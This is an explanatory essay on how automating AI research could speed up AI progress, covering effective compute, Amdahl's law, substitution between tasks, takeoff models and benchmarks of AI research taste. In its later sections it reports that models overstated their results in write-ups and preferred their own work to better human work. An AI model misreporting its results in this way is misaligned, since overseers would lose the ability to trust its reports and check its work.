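# How automating AI research would speed up AI progress: gradual ramp-up, division of labour and training time

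## What drives AI progress and what automation would change

Automated AI research means using AI systems to develop better AI systems, including proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. The companies that build the most advanced models now give a growing share of it to the models themselves. *When AI builds itself* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says this is already speeding up the company's work. How much faster AI would improve if models did all of the work depends on where improvement comes from and on how much research time is spent working rather than waiting for computers to finish.

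### Compute and software

AI systems improve when developers train them with more computing power (compute) and when they find better software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), define software as basically everything other than the hardware: the model's structure, the training algorithm, data selection, later fine-tuning, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary code that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages. Their example of progress from compute is GPT-3, which was essentially a larger GPT-2 but could write working programs and translate between languages.

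Researchers combine the two sources in a single measure, effective compute, which is the amount of training compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later the developer has 500 units, and new methods need only a fifth as much compute to reach any given level of ability. Training with 500 units now produces a model that would have taken 2,500 units with the old methods. Effective compute has grown 25-fold, with compute and software contributing a factor of five each. Forecasters usually assume that each doubling of effective compute improves a model by about the same amount, so they count progress in doublings. By that count, compute and software each contributed half of the progress in this example.

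Growth in compute is known more precisely than progress in software. The compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown about five-fold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, updated in November 2026. Developers have used more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better processors. For software, Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI gives a best guess of ten-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of two-fold to 50-fold. The range is wide because developers often do not disclose how much compute they used, and because benchmarks become too easy to compare models over many years.

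Compared with five-fold growth in compute, Ho's best guess would put software's share of recent progress at about 60 percent, and the ends of the range would put it at 30 and 70 percent. The forecasts that matter most here assume a share of either one half or two thirds, which are both defensible assumptions but not measurements.

The two sources are also not fully separate, because some inventions help large models far more than small ones. Ho cites a comparison by Hans Gundlach and colleagues between the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues conclude that innovations with the same benefit at every scale make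 up only about a tenth of the total gain. On their account, much of what looks like a stream of discoveries comes from a few discoveries whose benefits grow with compute.

If that is right, a company that stopped adding training compute would also make less software progress, and automated researchers would achieve less than most models predict. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> operations and the conclusion extrapolates from them to 10<sup>23</sup>. Ho also thinks that better training data explains a good part of the gains, and it is unclear how much the gains from better data depend on scale.

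### The research cycle

An improvement in software usually begins as an idea, such as a new way of filtering training data. A researcher writes the code for it and trains a small model with and without the change. Many changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so researchers test the promising ones in larger, more expensive experiments. The changes that still help go into a full training run, the continuous computation that produces a new model. Staff must test the new model before it can help with research into the next improvement.

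In a September 2026 account of its own research, OpenAI adds some less visible work: writing the tests used to judge a model's performance, building the infrastructure for experiments at scale, and catching bugs or misaligned behaviour during training. The company says a failure in any of these can delay the whole loop.

| Step | Labour | Compute | Time that extra labour cannot remove |
|---|---|---|---|
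| Idea | Nearly everything | Little | Little |
| Code | Nearly everything | Little | Little |
| Small experiment | Design and interpretation | Modest | Short |
| Larger experiment | Design and interpretation | Heavy | Longer |
| Full training run | Preparation and monitoring | Very heavy | Weeks or months for the largest models |
| Testing | Writing tests, judging results | Modest | Some |
| Use in research | Little | Enough to run many copies | Any waiting period the company sets |

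AI systems can supply research labour directly, but not compute, which a company has to divide between experiments, training the next model and serving customers. When research labour becomes abundant, compute for experiments becomes the scarcer input.

Time is a separate constraint from compute, because researchers choose each experiment based on the results of the last one. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of research judgment, that more time gives a researcher more rounds of learning, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round. Time constrains a full training run even more, since adding researchers won't finish it sooner once it has started. Eth and Davidson identify limited experiment compute and the months needed to train each generation of AI as the two main obstacles to self-sustaining acceleration, though they think developers could plausibly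 work around both.

### Three kinds of speed-up

Claims that AI makes research "several times faster" can refer to at least three quantities. Labour uplift is how many times more research labour gets done because of AI. Software speed-up is how many times faster software improves than it did in some earlier period. Overall speed-up is how many times faster AI improves, counting both software and added compute. In ordinary conditions, software speed-up is smaller than labour uplift because labour is only one input to software progress, and overall speed-up is smaller still because software is only one source of AI progress.

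Ryan Greenblatt works through the whole chain in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), a response to a survey figure that Anthropic had published about its Mythos Preview model. He assumes that the pace of software progress varies as

software speed-up = (labour uplift)<sup>0.55</sup> × (growth in experiment compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

If everyone at a company worked four times faster with the same experiment compute, software progress would be about 2.15 times faster. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to software and one third to larger training runs, which would keep growing at their old rate. The overall speed-up would therefore be two thirds of 2.15 plus one third, or roughly 1.75. The exponents are his judgment, and he also considers 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour. Those values would change the overall speed-up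 to about 2.1 or 1.3.

The last step of the chain works for any forecast. The overall speed-up is the software speed-up times software's share of past progress, plus compute's growth rate relative to its past rate times compute's share. If software and compute each contributed half of past progress, software now improves ten times faster, and compute keeps growing at its past rate, overall progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times faster.

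Davidson's papers give 5 for the same case because they hold compute fixed after full automation, so the second term drops to zero. The gap is small at high speeds but matters a great deal at low ones. With compute fixed, doubling the pace of software progress only makes up for the missing growth in compute, and AI as a whole improves no faster than before.

Even careful analysts can easily confuse one quantity with another. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that this means a labour uplift of about 2.8 if coding once took half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else. Using Greenblatt's exponents, he converts this uplift into a 1.77-fold speed-up of research and development. He then compares that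 speed-up with Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling in the overall pace of its AI progress, and estimates that the company would cross it at a labour uplift of about 3.5.

But 1.77 is the speed-up in software progress alone. With Greenblatt's final step included, the overall speed-up falls to about 1.5, and the uplift needed to double the overall pace rises to about 5.3. Someone describing the same quarter at the same company could therefore give a figure of 8, 2.8, 1.8 or 1.5, depending on which quantity they mean.

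Labour uplift has more than one meaning. Greenblatt distinguishes a company whose staff all work four times faster from a company with four times as many staff of the same quality. The larger staff is worth much less, because people working side by side duplicate effort and wait for one another. The share of work that AI performs is an even less informative measure, because a company where models write 90 percent of the code has not necessarily multiplied its research labour by ten.

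### Research taste and full automation

Much of the uncertainty about automation concerns one kind of labour, research taste. This is skill at choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn also include choosing the problem. *rTaste* (2026), another study of AI research agents, uses the term more narrowly for judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out.

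Taste matters more than its share of a researcher's day would suggest, because it determines how much a company learns from its compute. If an expert needs 20 hours on a chip to reach a certain result and a model needs 10, Jaffe and Sherburn say the model has twice the expert's taste. Doubling a researcher's taste helps that researcher as much as doubling the chip's speed. Better coding gets experiments ready sooner, but they still have to wait for the same chips. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, further gains in coding speed up progress less and less as experiment compute runs short, and the fastest scenarios depend mainly on improving taste.

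Full automation means that AI systems can do every AI research task that people do, including those that require research taste. Davidson's papers use the term ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", for such systems. The definition doesn't specify how many systems there are, which makes a large difference. A company could in principle automate everything with one slightly better system per researcher, or with a million far better ones.

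In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher and that each system thinks 30 times as fast as a person, which raises research labour 900-fold. "Equally capable" is a modest standard, because each system has to match only the researcher it replaces, not the best researcher. They consider such systems closer to a superhuman programmer with weaker research taste than to a superhuman researcher.

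A 900-fold increase in labour would not produce a 900-fold increase in speed, for the reasons already given. In Davidson and Houlden's main simulation, software progress jumps on the day of full automation to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. They acknowledge that a single jump is a simplification, because if fully automated research could make software progress 30 times faster, somewhat weaker systems might already have made it 10 times faster. They also think there is about a 60 percent chance that software progress would keep accelerating after the jump, as better software made the automated researchers more productive.

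## Partial automation and the tasks left to people

Long before AI systems can do every research task, they will do some and people will do the rest. The pace of the work will then depend mostly on the part left to people. If AI took over 80 percent of a researcher's work and did it instantly, the researcher would finish projects at most five times as fast. At 95 percent the limit would be 20 times as fast, so most of the possible speedup comes from automating the last part of the work.

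### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, and the formula now carries his name. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours of work. AI takes over tasks that used to fill a share f of those hours and does them s times as fast as the researcher did. The other tasks still take 100 × (1 − f) hours, while the automated ones take 100 × f/s. Dividing the old total by the new total gives

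speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f = 0.8 and s = 10, the researcher works for 20 hours and AI works for 8. The project takes 28 hours instead of 100, which is about 3.6 times as fast. A faster AI system could shorten the 8 hours but not the 20, so the speed-up could never exceed 1/(1 − f), or 5.

| Share of time automated (f) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
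| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | None |

These working hours exclude time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so the result is a labour uplift, not a software speed-up.

The upper limit doubles every time the share of work left to people halves. Automating one more percent of the work therefore raises the limit very little at first and a great deal near the end. Going from 50 to 51 percent raises it from 2 to 2.04, while going from 95 to 96 percent raises it from 20 to 25. AI's speed also starts to matter near the end. If 95 percent of a 100-hour project is automated and AI works ten times as fast as a person, the project takes 14.5 hours. AI's tasks take up 9.5 of those hours, so a faster system would help more than automating the last 5 percent.

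A smooth improvement in AI can therefore produce a late, steep rise in speed. Kwa's February 2026 research note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, illustrates this with a simple model. Kwa assumes that the automated share of work follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, that AI does its tasks instantly, and that the share never quite reaches 100 percent. Under his mid-range assumptions, going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes about 20 times as much effective compute. Three more 20-fold increases would bring the share to 88, 95 and 98 percent. Over these four steps, labour uplift would rise from 2 at 50 percent automation to 3.7, 8.4, 21 and 56. The automated share would level off just as the uplift was growing fastest, so anyone tracking only the share would miss the acceleration.

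Kwa, who describes his parameter values as educated guesses, estimates that AI had automated between 25 and 50 percent of AI research in January 2026, for an uplift of between 1.33 and 2. This share, f, is hard to measure directly because it refers to how researchers spent their time before AI took over any of it. In the 28-hour project above, human tasks fill 71 percent of the hours, so a time survey at that point would suggest that AI had automated less than a third of the work, when it had automated four fifths. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it expects the least automatable tasks in its own research to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

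### When tasks can partly replace one another

Amdahl's law treats a project as a fixed list of tasks that each need the same amount of work as before automation. Research is usually more flexible, because extra work on an automated task can replace some of the work that only people can do. For example, a researcher with unlimited help with coding might test an idea in three ways instead of spending a day deciding which test is best.

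Economists have long described machines replacing workers with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). In a simple version where all tasks count equally, output is

output = (average of x<sup>ρ</sup> over all tasks)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

where x is the amount of work done on a task. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how well extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. At ρ = 1, any task can fully replace any other. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes a product of powers, like Greenblatt's formula for labour and experiment compute. Below zero, neglected tasks hold back the whole, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, output depends entirely on the task that gets the least work.

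Now suppose AI automates a share f of the tasks and does an unlimited amount of work on them. If the people who used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human work as before. When ρ is negative, the automated tasks contribute nothing to the average, since a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. What remains simplifies to

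maximum speed-up = (1/(1 − f))<sup>1 − 1/ρ</sup>

With no substitution, the exponent is 1, which gives the upper limit from Amdahl's law. Kwa assumes this to be conservative. He reports that the AI Futures Model uses a substitution parameter of about −2 for coding tasks, which gives an exponent of 1.5. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) uses −0.5, which gives an exponent of 3.

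| Share of tasks automated | No substitution | ρ = −2 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |

When tasks can partly replace one another, the late rise is larger and starts at a lower level of automation. A five-fold gain requires 80 percent automation if tasks can't replace one another, about 66 percent at ρ = −2, and only 42 percent at ρ = −0.5. At high levels of automation, a forecaster's choice of ρ can matter more than their estimate of how much AI has automated.

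The larger figures need considerable caution because they assume unlimited AI work, and the speed-up approaches its maximum slowly as AI work increases. With half of the tasks automated and ρ = −0.5, doing ten times as much work on each automated task gives a speed-up of 3.8, and doing 100 times as much gives 6.1, still short of the maximum of 8. Davidson also points out that these gains are short-term, because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner. He describes the evidence for his value of ρ as only weakly relevant, since it comes from other parts of the economy. Nobody has measured how well the tasks of AI research substitute for one another.

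### Davidson's model of partial automation

Davidson's 2023 report was an early attempt to simulate the whole period of partial automation. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. A task counts as automatable if companies could profitably hand it to AI after at most a year of engineering and reorganisation, assuming there is enough computing power to run the necessary copies.

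Davidson first estimated the gap between the two milestones. His best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. He then simulated how quickly developers would close that gap. At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks that AI can do. It then uses a CES function to calculate how much this automation speeds up research on software and chips. The resulting improvements, along with rising investment, increase the effective compute of the next training run.

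With his best-guess values, the transition would take about five years, compared with about 12 if AI contributed nothing to research. He also ran the simulation many times with different assumptions and got a median of 2.9 years, with an 80 percent range of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

For software and chip research tasks alone, the median was longer, at 4.3 years. Davidson expected these tasks to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so the measured period starts earlier, when AI is weaker and progress is slower. By the time AI could do 20 percent of tasks in the wider economy, it might already do most tasks in AI research and be speeding up its own development.

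Davidson's simulation also includes tasks that neither people nor AI can do, because they require equipment. He made a "wild guess" that unlimited AI workers without more equipment would speed up chip research about 100-fold but increase the world's economic output only about six-fold. In software research, the compute used for experiments takes the place of equipment.

In a companion essay, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson thinks that automating 90 percent of cognitive tasks would speed up AI research and attract so much investment that the remaining 10 percent would follow before long. He says he used to give more weight to a common objection to forecasts like this, that AI might get stuck after automating 90 percent of tasks.

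That reply is convincing if the remaining tasks need only more effective compute. Davidson assumes this in his model, because he fills in the requirements between 20 and 100 percent by interpolation. But in his essay he gives reasons to expect a wide gap. AI does best where training data is plentiful, where checking an answer is easier than finding it, and where mistakes do little harm. It could automate many such tasks long before it could handle the others. Deciding which research direction deserves a year of a company's compute fits none of those conditions well. If the hardest tasks are like this, the wait at 90 percent could be long even while everything else moves quickly.

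The reviewer at the blog Astral Codex Ten tested how much the results depend on bottlenecks. Severe enough bottlenecks could remove the acceleration altogether, but this seemed to require parameter values inconsistent with real economies. The reviewer conceded that 100 million AI workers would be unusual, and that research might be unusually hard to speed up.

The model's dates have held up less well than its structure. Its median year for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043. In the model, investors recognise AI's potential only around 2034, which the Astral Codex Ten reviewer already thought was far too late. The model also left out delays in training and deploying new systems. Davidson allowed for these delays in his personal estimates, which had medians of three years for the whole economy and five for software and chip research.

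### How uneven automation is now

The best public data on which research tasks AI can complete come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November. OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents (AI systems that can write and run code over many steps) finished its researchers' tasks without human intervention, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

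Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help in 79 percent of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent when writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

OpenAI had described an earlier version of its method in September. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated the method for the November figures and warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Some of the improvement could come from people learning which tasks agents handle well. The figures also don't cover tasks that researchers never delegated, which probably include many of the hardest.

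To estimate roughly how these rates would affect a researcher's time, suppose that explaining and checking a delegated task takes a tenth of the time the researcher would have needed to do it, and that the researcher has to redo everything the agent doesn't finish alone. Delegation would then make the work about 1.15 times as fast at a success rate of 23 percent, 1.6 times at 46 percent, and 3.2 times at 79 percent. At 25 percent, the rate for model-serving code, the work would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

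A project split evenly between the work with the 79 percent rate and the work with the 25 percent rate would run about 1.7 times as fast. That is well below 2.2, the average of the two speedups (3.2 and 1.2), because the code, which is the slower half, would take up nearly three quarters of the remaining time. The estimate is pessimistic in one respect, since a researcher can often rescue a failed attempt with a hint. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

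OpenAI also sorted its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use of the agents grew in every category between January and August, notably for help with technical problems and monitoring runs. High-level planning, including the choice of what to research, remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

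Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). When they discussed ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, they credited people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. So AI has begun to contribute to the work left to people, though a few examples don't show how often. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), an Epoch AI study of whether models can come up with new methods, concludes that AI can't yet automate AI R&D.

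Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, which gives a sense of how large f might be for a whole company. The Rundown AI explains that leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index behind the estimate weights tasks by human working time, which is close to what Amdahl's law requires, although it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If that 26 percent took people no time, the uplift from it would be about 1.35. Supervision would reduce that figure, and AI's help with the other tasks would raise it.

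In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, the uplift is about 1.7. In Kwa's simple model, that corresponds to f = 0.4, which is within the range he guessed for January. But the survey question was hypothetical, and neither figure measures how much faster research actually went.

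### Reorganising projects around AI

All of these calculations assume that researchers divide their working time as they did before AI. But researchers can reorganise projects around what AI does well, which would raise f and make the gain larger than calculated. Davidson cites 2018 work by Brynjolfsson, which found that most occupations include some tasks suited to machine learning, but that employers usually have to redesign jobs to benefit. Early estimates of the gain from AI could therefore be too low because few teams have reorganised their work yet.

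One way to reorganise work is to run several projects at once. In the 28-hour example, the researcher is busy for only 20 hours. If the researcher spends the other 8 on a second project while AI works on the first, AI's speed no longer limits the total work done, and the researcher can complete five times as many projects as before, instead of 3.6 times. This already happens at OpenAI, where over two thirds of researchers have four or more agents working simultaneously at the busiest point of an average day, according to The Rundown AI. However, each project still takes 28 hours, which matters when the next project depends on its results.

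Agents also reduce the need to wait for colleagues. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of the work that staff in business functions did with Codex. With it, they could do work close to their own that used to require more help from specialists. In the company's research organisation, several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. A list of tasks and the hours they take would not include the time saved when a researcher no longer has to explain a problem to someone else and wait for an answer.

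The objection is therefore right that f isn't fixed. If reorganisation raised f just from 0.8 to 0.9, the upper limit would double from 5 to 10. But reorganising a project doesn't remove the need to decide what it is for. In a study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that people still chose what to build and let the agent work out how. Trying many ideas can replace some of the judgment about which is best, but each trial uses experiment compute, which reorganisation doesn't increase.

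Reorganisation can also create new work for people, especially checking. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. The Rundown AI suggests that AI companies could face a similar burden as agents propose more improvements to their models. A flawed improvement that gets into a full training run could cost far more than a flawed manuscript.

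The time people spend specifying tasks and checking results limits the gain even when AI can do every task. If this took a tenth of the time the work used to take, labour uplift could not exceed 10, and if it took a hundredth, the limit would be 100. To go beyond such limits, a company would have to make checking much faster or trust AI systems to do more of it.

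## How people and AI systems divide the research work

Amdahl's law fits a researcher who does every part of a project and can spend any hour that AI saves on the next task. But most researchers at a large AI company are specialists, so an hour saved in one team speeds up another team's work only if someone moves from the first team to the second.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers spread evenly over ten kinds of task, and every project needs all ten kinds in fixed proportion. AI then takes over five of them completely. If the 50 people who did those tasks stay where they are, the company finishes no more projects than before, because each of the other five kinds still has only ten people. If all 50 are spread evenly over the remaining five kinds, each has 20 people and output doubles. The AI is equally capable in both cases, so the difference in output comes entirely from reassigning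 people.

### What limits the move

An engineer who has spent years making training code run faster may be bad at choosing experiments. If the 50 people are half as productive in their new work as the people already doing it, they add the equivalent of 25 researchers, and output rises by half instead of doubling.

Learning new work also takes time, and this matters more as automation advances. When AI takes over the first of the ten kinds of task, a tenth of the staff needs new work. When only two kinds remain, each occupies half the staff, so the next step displaces 50 people. The last steps, which could bring the largest gains, therefore require the most people to move. If retraining takes six months, output stays flat for six months after each step, because the displaced staff can't contribute until they are trained. That delay is minor if AI takes over one kind of task every two years,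 but if it takes over one every three months, many people will be learning work that AI is about to do.

Some people also have to direct and check AI instead of moving to other tasks, and this work grows with output. Suppose that, for the same output, it takes a fifth of the time people used to spend on the automated tasks. The company then produces the most with about 17 people directing and checking AI and 83 on the other five kinds of task, which raises output about 1.7-fold. The people best placed to check AI's work are often those who used to do it, so some of the 50 can stay close to what they know. But if those who do move are half as productive, output rises only 1.4-fold.

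| What happens to the 50 people | People on the other five kinds of task | People directing and checking AI | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 50 | 0 | 1.0 |
| All move and are fully productive | 100 | 0 | 2.0 |
| All move and are half as productive | 100 (worth 75) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Some oversee AI; the rest move and are fully productive | 83 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Some oversee AI; the rest move and are half as productive | 86 (worth 68) | 14 | 1.4 |

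### Why people may keep tasks that AI does better

In this example AI takes every task it can do, but a company with limited AI labour would do better to give it only some of those tasks. This follows from comparative advantage, which economists since David Ricardo have used to explain trade between countries. Each worker should do the tasks for which they give up the least other work, even if somebody else is better at those tasks.

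Suppose a person can either code one experiment or design one experiment in an hour, while an AI system can code ten or design two. The AI system is faster at both, but it could code five experiments in the time it takes to design one, whereas a person could code only one. A company with 100 hours of human work and 10 hours of AI work completes 100 experiments if AI does all the coding and people do all the designing. If AI spends its time on design instead, the company completes only 60.

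As AI labour increases, AI does all the coding and starts designing as well. With 100 hours of AI work, the company completes 250 experiments, compared with 167 if it had no people. With 1,000 hours, it completes 1,750, compared with 1,667 without people. People's contribution falls from a third of the output to about a twentieth, even though the AI system's skill hasn't changed.

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) counts research as fully automated if firing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow technical progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25 percent, a threshold she calls arbitrary. In the example, the company reaches that point when its AI does about 150 hours of work for every 100 hours of human work. A company could therefore have AI that can do every research task and still depend heavily on people because it can't run enough copies.

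AI labour still costs money. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. An expert's eight-hour day costs about $950 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use for salary. List prices probably exceed what the computing costs OpenAI, but the agents also use chips that the company needs elsewhere.

AI can still be much cheaper per result when it can do a whole job. In Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal benchmark, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, while an attempt by a human expert cost $9,123. At these prices, people have little reason to keep doing a task that AI does equally well.

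Comparative advantage also leaves out delay. If a person needs a day to design the next experiment and an AI system needs ten minutes, the person holds up everything that depends on the result. A company in a hurry may give design to AI systems even when using people would be more economical.

### From writing code to overseeing

If companies first hand over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, people's work should change in a fairly predictable order. People would first write code with AI's help, then direct agents that carry out whole tasks, then mostly set goals and judge results, and eventually only oversee the work. These stages overlap, and one company can be at different stages in different kinds of work.

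AI-assisted coding is already standard practice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at the leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley code entirely through AI systems. They also increasingly use AI to write tests and check the code.

Directing agents is now common too, and one experiment measured how much human time it takes. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active human time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast. A better model can therefore considerably reduce the human time needed for a given result. But this was a pilot with a single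 task, and a script's speed is unusually easy to measure. It also compared the two models with each other, not with people working alone.

Evidence that people have moved on to setting goals and judging results is mixed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. Post-training is the further training that turns a raw model into a usable one. The Decoder also reported that Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. But Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute.

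These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. Anthropic's percentage is a poor measure of how much direction people still provide, because it counts every decision equally, from small choices to the choice of a research programme. The company also described Claude as handling incremental work between major paradigm shifts, so the claim doesn't cover the largest decisions.

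No company has reported reaching the stage where people only oversee. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, noted that the highest automation level in a chart Anthropic published in September was still at 0 percent. He thinks that level describes full autonomy on single tasks, which is much less than an AI system building its own successor.

### Can AI choose the experiments?

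People would need AI systems with good research taste before they could hand over more than coding. TasteVal provides the strongest evidence that models are acquiring part of it. To separate the choice of experiments from the coding, Jaffe and Sherburn had the model under test design experiments and interpret results, while a fixed coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Human experts worked through the same agent, so being good programmers gave them no advantage.

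Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and last up to 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that future models can't learn them, but they published another task that they didn't use. In it, the researcher chooses 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool about ten times as large, made up of raw web pages in nine languages. The goal is to make a small model trained on that selection predict high-quality text as well as possible.

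The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was used as the standard.

Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as that standard, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among the leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

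The improvement looks much slower if one ignores chip time and compares only the final scores. By that measure, the models' results relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration. Both trends can be right because scores usually rise slowly late in an attempt, so a model that is only slightly better can reach an expert's final score many hours sooner. The saved hours are valuable to a company short of experiment compute, but the models' discoveries aren't necessarily improving as quickly.

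Jaffe and Sherburn also found a weakness in how models interpret results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between runs by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually made one change at a time.

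### Inventing methods and finishing projects

Models do much worse when they have to come up with a new method. In Owen's study for Epoch AI, published in October, models had to find a way to improve training as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models had never seen this method. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models overstated these results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are little evidence of an ability to invent.

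This is a hard test, because the human method was good enough to publish and most ordinary researchers given the same budget would probably have fallen short too. Owen did not compare the models with such researchers, and one target is too few to estimate how often models would succeed on others. Still, a company that wants to replace its researchers with AI needs the AI to have some successes of this kind, even if any one researcher has them only occasionally.

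Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave the agents two research questions from human researchers' unpublished work and asked those researchers to review the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same kinds of ways.

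According to the newsletter *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the coauthors recorded their predictions before the agents started, which made it harder to reinterpret the outcome afterwards. But two projects are a very small sample, and reviewers who have worked on a question may favour their own approach to it.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work. In a first round in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) summed up the result in *The Epoch Brief* as "not yet". In November, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the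 two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious problem for any plan to reduce oversight by having AI check AI, because the checker has to recognise which work is better. This preference, the overstated write-ups in Owen's study and the unrepeated experiments in TasteVal suggest that people will keep judging results for some time after they stop designing experiments.

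### Why the tests point in different directions

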